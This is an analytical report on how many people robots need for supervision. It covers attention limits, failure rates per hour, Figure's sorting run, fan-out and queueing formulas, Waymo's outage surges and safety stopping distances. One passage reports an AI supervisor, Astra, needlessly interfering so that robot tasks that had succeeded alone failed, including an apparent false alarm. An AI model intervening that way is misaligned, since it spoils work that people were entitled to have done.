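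Another approach is to change what the robots do on screen. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded where people looked while watching two robots through six camera views, and asked them why their gaze had moved. Some patterns were common to many participants, while others varied from person to person. A designer could use such records to keep one robot from drawing attention while another does something risky. The study tested the recording tool and did not measure whether such changes help people catch more faults.

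Rotating supervisors every half hour would keep each person within the limit on attention, but each new supervisor needs time to catch up on what the robots are doing. If that takes 15 minutes, the low end of Bainbridge's range for control rooms, each 30-minute watch requires 45 minutes of paid time. A simple site might need a much shorter handover. None of these robot studies compared different lengths of watch, so an employer would have to find the right length by trial.

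To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggests having them control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. None of the 18 pooled experiments trained people by showing them failures beforehand, so we can't tell from them how much such practice would reduce the harm. In the tunnel study, the experienced group gave the most useful help, which suggests that practice is worthwhile. But some of that group had used the simulator for years, and a short course might achieve much less.

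Companies can plant faults to test whether supervisors catch them, which is meant to counter both boredom and overtrust. The effect of such a reminder may be brief. In the experiment with AI agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the visible failures weren't planted as tests, but if the effect fades after one task, companies would need to test constantly. Bainbridge also warns against artificially increasing the rate of failures, because operators will stop trusting the system. Telling them afterwards which faults were tests might reduce that problem, and the company would at least learn how much its supervisors miss.

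Software could also take over the watching. An AI supervisor doesn't get bored, but it can still interfere when it should leave the robot alone. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model called Astra supervised a robot-control model from Xiaomi. Astra rescued 37 of the 85 tasks that the robot had failed alone, but 11 tasks that the robot had completed alone failed under supervision. When the robot had gone for the wrong target, Astra rescued six of 20 failures. When the robot had chosen correctly but failed to carry out a task that it never completed alone, Astra rescued a fifth of the failures. In what may have been a false alarm, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

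A warning system that only alerts a person would avoid some of that interference. *EgoOddball* (2026) lists the requirements for such a system, including that warnings arrive early enough even after processing time and that the number of false alarms is tolerable. In its own tests, it found a small improvement in prediction but could not confirm a useful warning at the start of a failure.

Companies may still be tempted to have the same people answer robots' questions and monitor the fleet. An expert consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* said that remote driving is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. But people are better at answering questions than at monitoring, which they do badly, and each call would distract them from the other robots.

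Scheduled checks are a more promising use of a supervisor's time. For catching human errors, Bainbridge generally prefers checking the effects of actions to checking each step, and the same principle suits robots. A surveyor could check every hour whether a trench matches the plan, which has a clear answer, and nobody would have to watch the excavator in between. The interval would depend on how much damage the machine could do before the next check. An hour might be fine when the excavator is moving a pile of soil, but it would be far too long when it is digging beside a gas main.

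## How reliable robots are without help

A supervisor's lapses matter more when the robot fails more often. Nieves expects robots to keep failing on new things, while those who expect supervision to fade cite cases where robots already rarely fail. Both views have some support because reliability varies widely between tasks. Humanoid robots have sorted parcels on a looping conveyor for more than eight days without remote control, yet one of the newest robot models succeeds only about half the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

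### Why percentages mislead

A success rate of 99.9% sounds nearly perfect. For an arm that makes 25 picks a minute, it means 1.5 failures an hour.

| Success rate per pick | Failures per hour | Failures per eight-hour shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75 | 600 | 48 seconds |
| 99% | 15 | 120 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.5 | 12 | 40 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 6.7 hours |
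| 99.999% | 0.015 | 0.12 | 67 hours |

Raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten failures, a larger share than the four out of five removed by going from 50% to 90%. For staffing a warehouse, the time between failures is a more useful measure than the success rate.

How often a robot fails also depends on how fast it works. An excavator that loads one truck every five minutes with a 99.9% success rate fails about once every 83 hours, while the parcel arm with the same success rate fails every 40 minutes.

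### What a failure costs

Failures also differ in who has to deal with them.

| What happens | Example | Who deals with it | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot repairs the failure itself | It loses its grip and tries again | Nobody | Seconds |
| The robot needs a remote answer | It cannot tell where one parcel ends and the next begins | A person at a screen | Seconds, plus any wait |
| The robot needs hands on site | A parcel falls on the floor, or a wrist joint breaks | Somebody in the building | Minutes or hours |
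| The robot injures someone | An arm hits a worker | Medics, managers and investigators | Possibly permanent harm |

The arm that succeeds 99% of the time fails 15 times an hour. If it can repair each failure itself in ten seconds, it loses two and a half minutes an hour and needs no human help. If a remote worker has to resolve each failure with a click that takes six seconds, the worker spends a minute and a half an hour on the arm. But if each failure requires a five-minute visit, the visits take 75 minutes an hour, which is more than one full-time attendant can cover. At a 99.99% success rate, the visits take an average of only 45 seconds an hour.

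All of these counts miss some mistakes at first. For example, a parcel with its label facing the wrong way may go to the wrong place, and someone further along has to find it.

Companies have to decide which of these events to count. When the American company Figure put its second humanoid model to work in a BMW car plant, it defined an intervention as a person having to pause or reset the robot, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Resets that the robot performs itself don't count, however frequent they are. This is a fair measure of human labour, but it leaves out lost time and spoiled work.

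### Figure's 200 hours

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its newer model, Figure 03, sorting parcels at its headquarters in San Jose, California. One robot at a time stood at a conveyor, found the barcode on each parcel, picked the parcel up and put it down with the barcode underneath. A battery lasts about four hours, so the other robots waited on chargers and took over automatically. Figure had planned an eight-hour run but kept extending it until it reached 200 hours, or about 50 stints, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

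Some reports give a total of 149,000 parcels for the run, while heise gives 249,560. Figure's own running count supports the higher number. *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company announced more than 38,000 parcels after 30 hours and that its livestream passed 50,000 after about 40. That is about 1,250 an hour, or 250,000 in 200 hours. At that pace, the robots would have reached 149,000 after about 119 hours, so the lower total is probably a count from partway through the run.

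Figure's robots made mistakes, although Brett Adcock, the company's chief executive, said there were no failures. heise reported that they dropped some parcels and placed others incorrectly on the belt. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, saw barcodes facing the wrong way and a parcel knocked off the conveyor, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. Adcock also said that the AI model triggers an automatic reset when a robot gets stuck, and that a robot with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes over. "No failures" therefore seems to have meant that nothing stopped the work permanently. Neither heise nor humanoid.guide gives the number of resets or misplaced parcels.

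A run without "failures" could still include many misplaced parcels. Figure AI's *Scaling Helix* reports that the company's previous robot turned labels the right way about 95% of the time on the same kind of work. At that rate, 200 hours of sorting would leave about 12,500 labels facing the wrong way, or roughly one a minute. The newer model is probably better, but a claim of zero failures does not show by how much.

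The same report's results suggest that demonstrations alone are a slow way to reach very high reliability, as one would expect from Goldberg's data gap. When Figure increased its training data from 10 hours of human demonstrations to 60, the share of wrongly turned labels fell from 11.8% to 5.6%. If every further sixfold increase had the same effect, getting down to 0.1% would take nearly a million hours. This is a crude extrapolation from two points. Figure also made gains by redesigning the model. It gave the robot a short visual memory, so that it would not check the same side of a parcel twice, and a basic sense of touch from force measurements.

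The task was also narrow. According to humanoid.guide, the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same parcels. He regarded the run as a test of reliability, not of the speed a busy warehouse would need. The loop also brought no new packaging, which Nieves considers a permanent difficulty. Howard said the robots were doing only one small part of parcel sorting and still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics.

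Figure's ten-hour contest between a robot and an intern called Aime is better evidence about speed. Aime sorted 12,924 parcels and the robot 12,732, a difference of 1.5%. ProPakistani reports that the robot took the lead around the fifth hour, when Aime went to the bathroom, but he caught up again. His average of 2.79 seconds per parcel, compared with the robot's 2.83, includes the meal and rest breaks that California law requires, so he was clearly faster while he was working. If his breaks totalled an hour, his working pace was about 2.5 seconds per parcel.

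By the end, Aime had blisters and said his forearm felt broken. He could not have repeated the performance that night, whereas a team of robots working at the same pace would sort more than 30,000 parcels in 24 hours. The published scores count how many parcels each side sorted, but not how many mistakes each made.

### What a clean run can prove

A robot's failure rate may be above zero even after a run without failures. Statisticians use a simple calculation called the rule of three to work out how high it could be.

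Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through *n* attempts without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the point at which it would be a one-in-20 event, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

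*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A robot with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of completing *n* attempts without a failure, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The rule also works for hours of operation if failures are equally likely at any time.

If nobody had to help during Figure's 200 hours, the upper bound on the intervention rate is 3/200, or 0.015 an hour, which is one every 67 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but the run is too short to rule out a robot team that needs help two or three times in a week of continuous operation. At that rate, about one eight-hour shift in nine would include a call for help.

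Figure's robots handled 249,560 parcels, which puts the bound, counted in parcels, at about one intervention per 83,000. At Sereact's reported rate of one request for help in about 53,000 picks, a fleet would have had less than a 1% chance of handling that many parcels without a request. Figure's robots appear to have done better, but Sereact's robots work in real warehouses with changing stock.

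That difference matters because the rule holds only if future attempts resemble past ones. For unfamiliar parcels, *n* is the number of different parcels the robots met, not the number of times they picked one up. If the loop held 200 different parcels, the upper bound for the failure rate on new ones would be 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, a robot handling 25 new parcels a minute would fail about 22 times an hour.

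A company can also make a robot look more reliable than it is by showing only its best attempt. If a robot really needed help every 67 hours, one attempt in 20 would last 200 hours without help, and a company that made 20 attempts in private would have a 64% chance of at least one such run. Figure broadcast its run and set the eight-hour target at the outset, which makes this selection less likely. However, Jungco notes that the results come from the company's own livestream, not an independent audit.

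The 200 hours are even weaker evidence about wear. At least three robots shared the work, so each ran for at most 67 hours on average. A joint that typically wears out after 1,000 hours would probably have lasted that long without trouble.

Injuries are much harder to rule out than stoppages. To show with the same confidence that a robot injures someone no more than once in a million hours, a company would need three million hours of work near people without an injury. Figure's run was one 15,000th as long. A hundred robots working day and night would take about three and a half years to complete those hours, and a single injury would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million.

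### Robots at customers' sites

Figure's earlier work at BMW lasted much longer than the livestream. Over 11 months at the Spartanburg plant in South Carolina, the company's Figure 02 robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The task varied little. A robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within five millimetres.

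Figure AI set a target of loading all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no interventions in a shift. At the target time of 84 seconds per cycle, the robot would complete about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift, and with 99% success, about four would fail. The robot could meet both targets only if it corrected those loads itself, or if somebody fixed them without pausing or resetting it. The company's account does not give the success or intervention rate it achieved.

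The forearm was reportedly the part that failed most often. Designers had to fit electronics and three directions of movement into a small, hot space. For Figure 03, they removed a circuit board and the moving cables in the wrist. Neither better AI nor a remote worker could have fixed those breakdowns, so even a robot that never needs advice will still need a mechanic.

Figure 03 has since gone to the same plant for a more varied job, according to Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*. The robot picks parts, which may have shifted, turned or partly covered one another, in the order the assembly line needs. It also pulls a heavy metal cart. The company calls this a first demonstration and gives no success rate, so the 1,250 hours of loading sheet metal are not yet evidence of reliability at this job.

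Stretch, a wheeled Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers, has the largest total. It had moved more than 50 million boxes at commercial sites by December 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The fleet handles about 800,000 a week for customers such as DHL, Gap and Maersk. Boxes are easier to grip than plastic bags, but these come from many companies and can shift in the trailer on the road. This record is far better evidence that the robots are useful in ordinary work than a demonstration would be.

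The figure of 50 million boxes counts successes, so it is compatible with almost any failure rate. The fleet would need help about 800 times a week if workers had to step in once every 1,000 boxes, but about eight times a week if they had to step in once every 100,000, and it could reach 50 million at either rate. Robotics & Automation News also says that customers can assign employees to operate the robots, so "autonomously unloaded" doesn't mean that nobody was on duty.

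The word "autonomous" is similarly unclear when applied to Amazon's Proteus robot. Dent (2026), in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, reports that employees can direct the latest version in everyday language. If people give Proteus its goals, it works under supervised autonomy. Plain-language commands make that supervision easier, but they are not evidence of how often the robot gets stuck.

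### What happens when the task varies

General-purpose robots quickly become less reliable as tasks become more varied. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, in November 2026. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, which picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed and placed them in matching containers. Another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together, they succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

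凤凰网 adds that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. Without the number of attempts, it is hard to know how far to trust the percentage. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to more than 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

The meaning of a 96% success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose a container holds ten brackets. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, it fills only about two containers in three without a mistake. If it fills 96% of containers correctly, its success rate per bracket is about 99.6%, and it makes about a tenth as many mistakes as in the first case. Either way, a production line would need a person or another machine to catch the errors. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*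 (2026) quotes an online commenter who said that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line.

DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. The figures for individual tasks vary widely, as do those for the previous model in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

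| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets on a car production line | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | Gemini Robotics 2 | 76% |
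| Picking things up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 46% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |

The same robot removed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but inserted one in only 36%. Inserting a bulb requires lining up the thread, which probably depends more on touch. The success rate for removal is a poor guide to the rate for insertion, even though one task looks like the reverse of the other. This supports what Goldberg and Brooks say about the difficulty of contact.

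Even so, progress is fast. 智东西 reports that the baseline model never managed to close the toolbox lid or use the dustpan. The success rate on a task can rise from zero to 93% in one generation of models. But at 93%, a robot still fails about once in 14 attempts, and the earlier table shows how much lower its failure rate must be before anyone can leave it alone for a shift.

### Where robots already work alone for long periods

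Robots now work for long periods without advice when the task repeats one kind of movement on objects within known limits. Parcel sorting on a loop is the clearest case. In commercial use, picking robots in Swiss warehouses work through nights and Sundays, and Bedrock's excavators dig in bulk with empty cabs. Trailer unloading probably belongs here too, given the volume Stretch handles, but without a published intervention rate, nobody outside the company can tell how long a robot usually works before it needs help. In all these jobs, the machine can usually stop or try again without doing much harm.

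How long an employer can safely leave a robot alone depends on the evidence of its reliability. If a warehouse closes from Saturday evening to Monday morning, about 36 hours, and wants a 95% chance that its robot will still be working when staff return, the robot must need help no more than once in about 700 hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 2,100 hours without an intervention. Figure's 200 hours are too few, since they leave open up to a 42% chance of a stoppage over such a weekend. A company with a fleet can gather the evidence quickly, as ten identical robots could log 2,100 hours in about nine days. Even if one robot did stop, the warehouse would lose at most a weekend's output from it.

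Records from these tasks are weak evidence of how reliable a robot will be when each job differs from the last. A year of trouble-free bulk digging adds nothing to *n* for digging trenches beside gas mains, and handling a million parcels adds nothing for tying rubbish bags. Reliability data is hardest to collect in disaster response, because real disasters are too rare to provide enough missions. If a mission lasts two hours, a rescue robot would need 100 missions without help to match Figure's 200 hours. Teams could get the hours from exercises, but a robot that has learned its way around a training site may be less reliable in unfamiliar rubble.

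## How many robots one person can supervise

A robot that often needs help can still be cheap to supervise if a person can fix each problem in a few seconds. Nieves's case for keeping human supervisors depends on this, because he expects robots never to stop needing help. An employer pays half a wage per robot if one person can look after only two, but an eightieth of a wage if one person can look after 80, which leaves little reason to get rid of supervision.

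### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* estimates it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works well unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person takes to help it.

A robot works through its neglect time, stops making good progress, gets help and starts again. Its share of the person's attention is therefore

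*interaction time* / (*neglect time* + *interaction time*).

A robot that takes up a tenth of a person's attention leaves room for nine more. Fan-out is one divided by this share, which simplifies to

*fan-out* = *neglect time* / *interaction time* + 1.

The added 1 is the robot that the person is helping while the others work. Under teleoperation the neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is about one. At the other extreme, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* mentions factory robots that run for days or months after one day of setup.

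For example, a parcel arm that makes 25 picks a minute and needs help once every 200 picks will need it every 480 seconds. If help takes six seconds, as at Plus One, one person can supervise at most 480/6 + 1, or 81 robots. Halving the interaction time or doubling the neglect time would raise the ceiling to 161, so improving the screen can help as much as improving the robot.

A longer neglect time is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot driving slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it gets no more done. They also imagine a robot that works for long periods on instructions written in formal logic. Writing the instructions could take so long that the person would have less free time.

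In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) consider how a supervisor could use the time freed by a robot's autonomy to manage several robots. They describe an experiment in which Jacob Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while driving a robot. With the more autonomous of two control schemes, people completed many more sums and drove slightly better, although there were very few participants.

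In practice, one person can usually supervise fewer robots than the ceiling. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. If a crew chief needed another six seconds to make sense of each picture, the ceiling would fall from 81 robots to 41.

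Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long they made progress. The times were much shorter in actual use. People saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early, and they often set short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. A company that times its robots on a test course with nobody at the controls could make the same mistake.

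### Waiting for help

A person supervising 81 robots never gets a break, and the formula works only if each robot asks for help just as the person finishes with the previous one. Real requests come irregularly, so some robots have to wait.

The simplest queueing model assumes that requests come at random, that the time to answer varies randomly around its average, and that one person takes the requests in order. If the person is busy for a fraction *b* of the time, the average wait before help starts is

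*interaction time* × *b* / (1 − *b*).

Forty of the parcel arms produce one request every 12 seconds. The person is busy half the time, and the average wait is six seconds. With 70 arms, the person is busy 87.5% of the time and the average wait is 42 seconds, so 75% more arms make the wait seven times as long. The last column of the table assumes an illustrative wage of $36 an hour.

| Robots per person | Time the person is busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over 30 seconds | Labour cost per robot-hour |
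|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 2 seconds | 0.6% | $1.80 |
| 40 | 50% | 6 seconds | 4% | $0.90 |
| 60 | 75% | 18 seconds | 21% | $0.60 |
| 70 | 87.5% | 42 seconds | 47% | $0.51 |

The formula is approximate because it ignores the fact that stopped robots make no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. A model that includes this effect gives an average wait of about five seconds with 40 robots and 22 seconds with 70.

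With 40 robots per supervisor, supervision costs about 0.06 cents per parcel. Increasing the number to 70 saves another 39 cents per robot-hour, but each arm then spends about 3% more of its time stopped and makes nearly 50 fewer picks an hour. If a pick is worth more than about 0.8 cents, the employer loses money by going from 40 robots to 70.

Problems that take longer to fix cost far more. If an excavator works for four hours between problems and each one takes a technician an hour, including travel, the formula gives five excavators per technician. That costs $7.20 per machine-hour, not counting any time machines spend waiting for a technician.

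### Ratios in real use

The number of robots per operator can rise quickly, as it did with sidewalk delivery robots in Seoul. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin, started its service with four robots in February 2025. At first, one operator had to watch two or three robots continuously on a screen, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). By April 2026 one operator covered more than ten robots, and by December more than 20, about the whole fleet.

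Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level over the same period. Fan-out rose roughly eightfold, as the formula predicts if each intervention takes as long as before. But the operator's job also changed, because Woowa's system now gives operators a task only when a robot needs help. An operator who has to watch every robot has no free time, however rarely the robots need help, so part of the increase in fan-out probably came from ending the constant watching.

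Woowa's figure of 99.2% is the share of distance that its robots cover without human intervention, although the headline calls it the share of journeys. The two can be very different. If each intervention covers 20 metres, 0.8% of the distance means one intervention every 2.5 kilometres, which is about as far as the service reaches from the store. If each covers 200 metres, it means one every 25 kilometres. A robot covers no distance while it stands still waiting for an answer, so long waits would not lower the percentage.

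One operator now covers Woowa's whole fleet, so more reliable robots will not reduce its labour costs unless the fleet grows or the operator takes on other work. The company plans to deliver to apartment doors next year (Lim, 2026, *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*). Lifts and corridors may again shorten the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without human attention.

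In the United States, Serve Robotics reported in December 2026 that new software had cut supervisor interventions on its delivery robots by a third (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). If the robots' working hours stayed the same, each robot now works about one and a half times as long between interventions, and one person could supervise nearly 50 percent more robots.

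Waymo's driverless taxis have a higher ratio of cars to people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. The agents answer questions from the cars and do not monitor them continuously. With more than 400,000 rides a week, even agents working without pause would have had less than two minutes per ride. The share of that time they need is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

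*Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reports that one operator supervised three rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico in September 2026. Three is few compared with Seoul, but the runway may not have needed more. Olsen and Wood use the term task saturation for the point at which extra robots add nothing because there is no work for them. The operator could therefore handle at least three rollers, and perhaps many more.

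| Machines | Machines per person | What the person does | Labour cost per machine-hour at $36 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul delivery robots at launch | 2 to 3 | Watches every robot continuously | $12 to $18 |
| Puerto Rico rollers | 3 | Supervises all three on one runway | $12 |
| Plus One's parcel arms | 20 or more | Answers questions about pictures | $1.80 or less |
| Seoul delivery robots, December 2026 | More than 20 | Takes on a task when a robot needs help | Less than $1.80 |
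| Waymo taxis, February 2026 | About 43 | Answers questions from the cars | About $0.84 |

The largest saving comes from ending continuous watching. After that, even doubling the ratio saves less than a dollar an hour for each machine.

### When many robots need help at once

These averages assume that robots run into problems independently of one another. If a new plastic wrapper stops all 40 parcel arms at once, the average wait rises from the usual six seconds to about two minutes, and the last arm waits almost four minutes.

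Waymo had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge of questions created a backlog, and late answers added to the congestion, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges.

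Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area during the peak of the outage. If all of them had requested help at once, a staff of about 70 agents, the number on duty two months later, would have had about 12 cars each. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that nearly 1,600 cars froze for at least two minutes, which is almost twice Waymo's figure and hard to reconcile with it.

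The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. In its account of a public hearing, SFCTA reported that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, blamed the way Waymo ran its service rather than the cars' software.

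The traffic jam on 4 July 2026 had more to do with physical obstacles, including dead batteries that extra remote staff could not have recharged. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and some drivers spent over three hours stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre, agreed to limit where passengers could call a car, and arranged for a team to take manual control of stuck cars. But according to The Star, several cars ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic.

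Robots can also block each other. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for a fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line does not know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". Each breakdown makes the next one more likely, and a queueing model that assumes requests for help are independent leaves this out.

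Koopman told The New York Times, in an article that The Star reprinted, that driverless cars often fail to detect that they are in trouble, so they do not request help. Estimating neglect time from the number of requests would then make it too long, because a car that drives into a closed lane without requesting help appears to be working well.

Boris Sofman, Bedrock's chief executive, told Construction Dive that building sites should have fewer problems like the July jam because his company's machines will be spread across the country. His reasoning holds for local causes, since a storm in Nevada does not stop an excavator in Texas. Sharing supervisors between sites also shortens ordinary queues. Having ten people supervise 700 of the parcel arms together would have the same labour cost as having each supervise 70 separately, but the average wait would be about three seconds instead of 42.

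Distance between machines does not prevent failures from causes they all share, such as a faulty software update or a network failure at the remote post. Several excavators may also work on the same large site, where one that stops in the wrong place can block the trucks that serve the others. Spreading machines out also slows physical help. A remote supervisor can respond to an excavator in any state within seconds, but a mechanic may have to drive for hours.

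### Spare staff, priorities and safe waiting

A company could employ enough people for the worst surge, but most would have little to do on an ordinary day. Clearing 40 simultaneous six-second calls within 30 seconds takes eight people, which would raise the labour cost per robot-hour from 90 cents to $7.20. A cheaper option is to train staff with other duties to answer calls during a surge. They would need regular practice, and the company could not also rely on them to notice silent faults, since people who only watch soon lose attention.

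A supervisor can keep the total cost of delays low, at almost no expense, by dividing each stopped robot's cost per minute by the minutes of help it needs and starting with the highest result. Suppose an excavator costs $10 a minute and needs five minutes of help, while a parcel arm costs $1 a minute and needs 0.1 minutes (six seconds). The excavator scores 2 and the arm scores 10. The arm should go first, because the excavator then waits only six seconds longer. A robot that endangers someone or blocks an ambulance should come before both, whatever its score. Emergency services also need a phone line with its own staff, so that a surge of routine questions cannot delay their calls.

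When many robots need help with the same problem, one answer could serve them all. A crew chief could show all 40 arms how to handle the new wrapper and clear the queue in seconds, but a wrong answer would also reach all 40. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says its cars can reject bad suggestions, but this car did not. Trying a shared answer on one robot first would limit the damage.

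Staffing also depends on what a robot does while it waits for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a low-risk state from one that simply pauses. A parcel arm can simply pause, but a taxi that pauses in a junction blocks traffic. An excavator that lowers its bucket and moves off the access road before calling for help can wait through a surge in requests, so its owner can staff for an ordinary day.

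If a robot cannot wait safely, somebody has to be free as soon as it requests help. Even with 20 parcel arms per person, one request in four comes while the person is busy with another. Such delays hardly matter in a warehouse, but they would be too frequent for robots on an unstable floor in a collapsed building. A rescue team may therefore need one person per robot, or two per robot as Murphy recommends, even if the robots rarely request help. In DARPA's tunnel contest, a supervisor with only four robots was too busy to notice some of the data they sent.

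## What safety rules require of the machine and the supervisor

Remote supervisors can't react quickly enough to stop a moving machine before it hits somebody close by, however many of them a company employs. If a machine is moving at 1.5 metres a second, roughly walking pace, and a supervisor needs two seconds to see a worker step out and press stop, the machine travels three metres before it begins to brake.

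The worker is usually moving too, so safety engineers add up several distances:

*safe separation* = *person's speed* × (*reaction time* + *braking time*) + *machine's speed* × *reaction time* + *braking distance*,

plus a margin for measurement errors. In the table, the worker walks towards the machine at 1.6 metres a second, and the machine takes one second to brake.

| | Remote person reacts in 2 seconds | On-board system reacts in 0.2 seconds |
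|---|---|---|
| Machine's travel before braking | 3.0 metres | 0.3 metres |
| Machine's travel while braking | 0.75 metres | 0.75 metres |
| Worker's travel until the machine stops | 4.8 metres | 1.9 metres |
| Separation needed | 8.6 metres | 3.0 metres |

The two-second figure also applies only if the supervisor is looking at the right machine. A supervisor who checks 20 machines in turn, for two seconds each, looks away from each one for 38 seconds, and a machine can travel 57 metres in that time.

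The machine itself therefore has to stop for a nearby person, and this stop is a safety function, meaning one whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Designers of robot controls commonly aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate in trial runs would take far too long, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. They also duplicate important parts so that a single fault cannot disable the stop.

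That method suits a laser scanner, which fails mostly when a part breaks. A neural network that recognises people can fail even when every part works, for example when a worker is crouching or carrying a sheet of plywood. In November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers at a South Korean distribution centre crushed a technician who was checking its sensor, apparently because it failed to distinguish him from a box. A company should not rely on a picking robot's vision software to protect people, because that software is designed to find the next box.

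### Ways to stop, and robots that fall over

A machine makes a protective stop by itself when a safeguard detects danger, such as someone breaking a light beam at the entrance to a robot's enclosure. It may restart once the area is clear, as Bedrock's excavators do. With separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the machine slows down as the gap shrinks. It stops before the gap becomes smaller than the formula allows. A slower machine travels less distance during the reaction time and needs less room to brake.

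A person uses an emergency stop when something has gone wrong. The machine then stays still until someone deliberately resets and restarts it. An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the problem, so it can back up the automatic stops but not replace them.

Many machines can finish a stop by cutting power to their motors and letting brakes hold them. A walking robot that loses power can fall, and the stop may happen because someone is close. A falling humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit anyone within about 1.7 metres. It could crouch before the power goes off, but crouching takes time, so the robot would have to keep farther from people. Designers could also give the balancing motors a backup power supply, or keep people out of reach of a fall.

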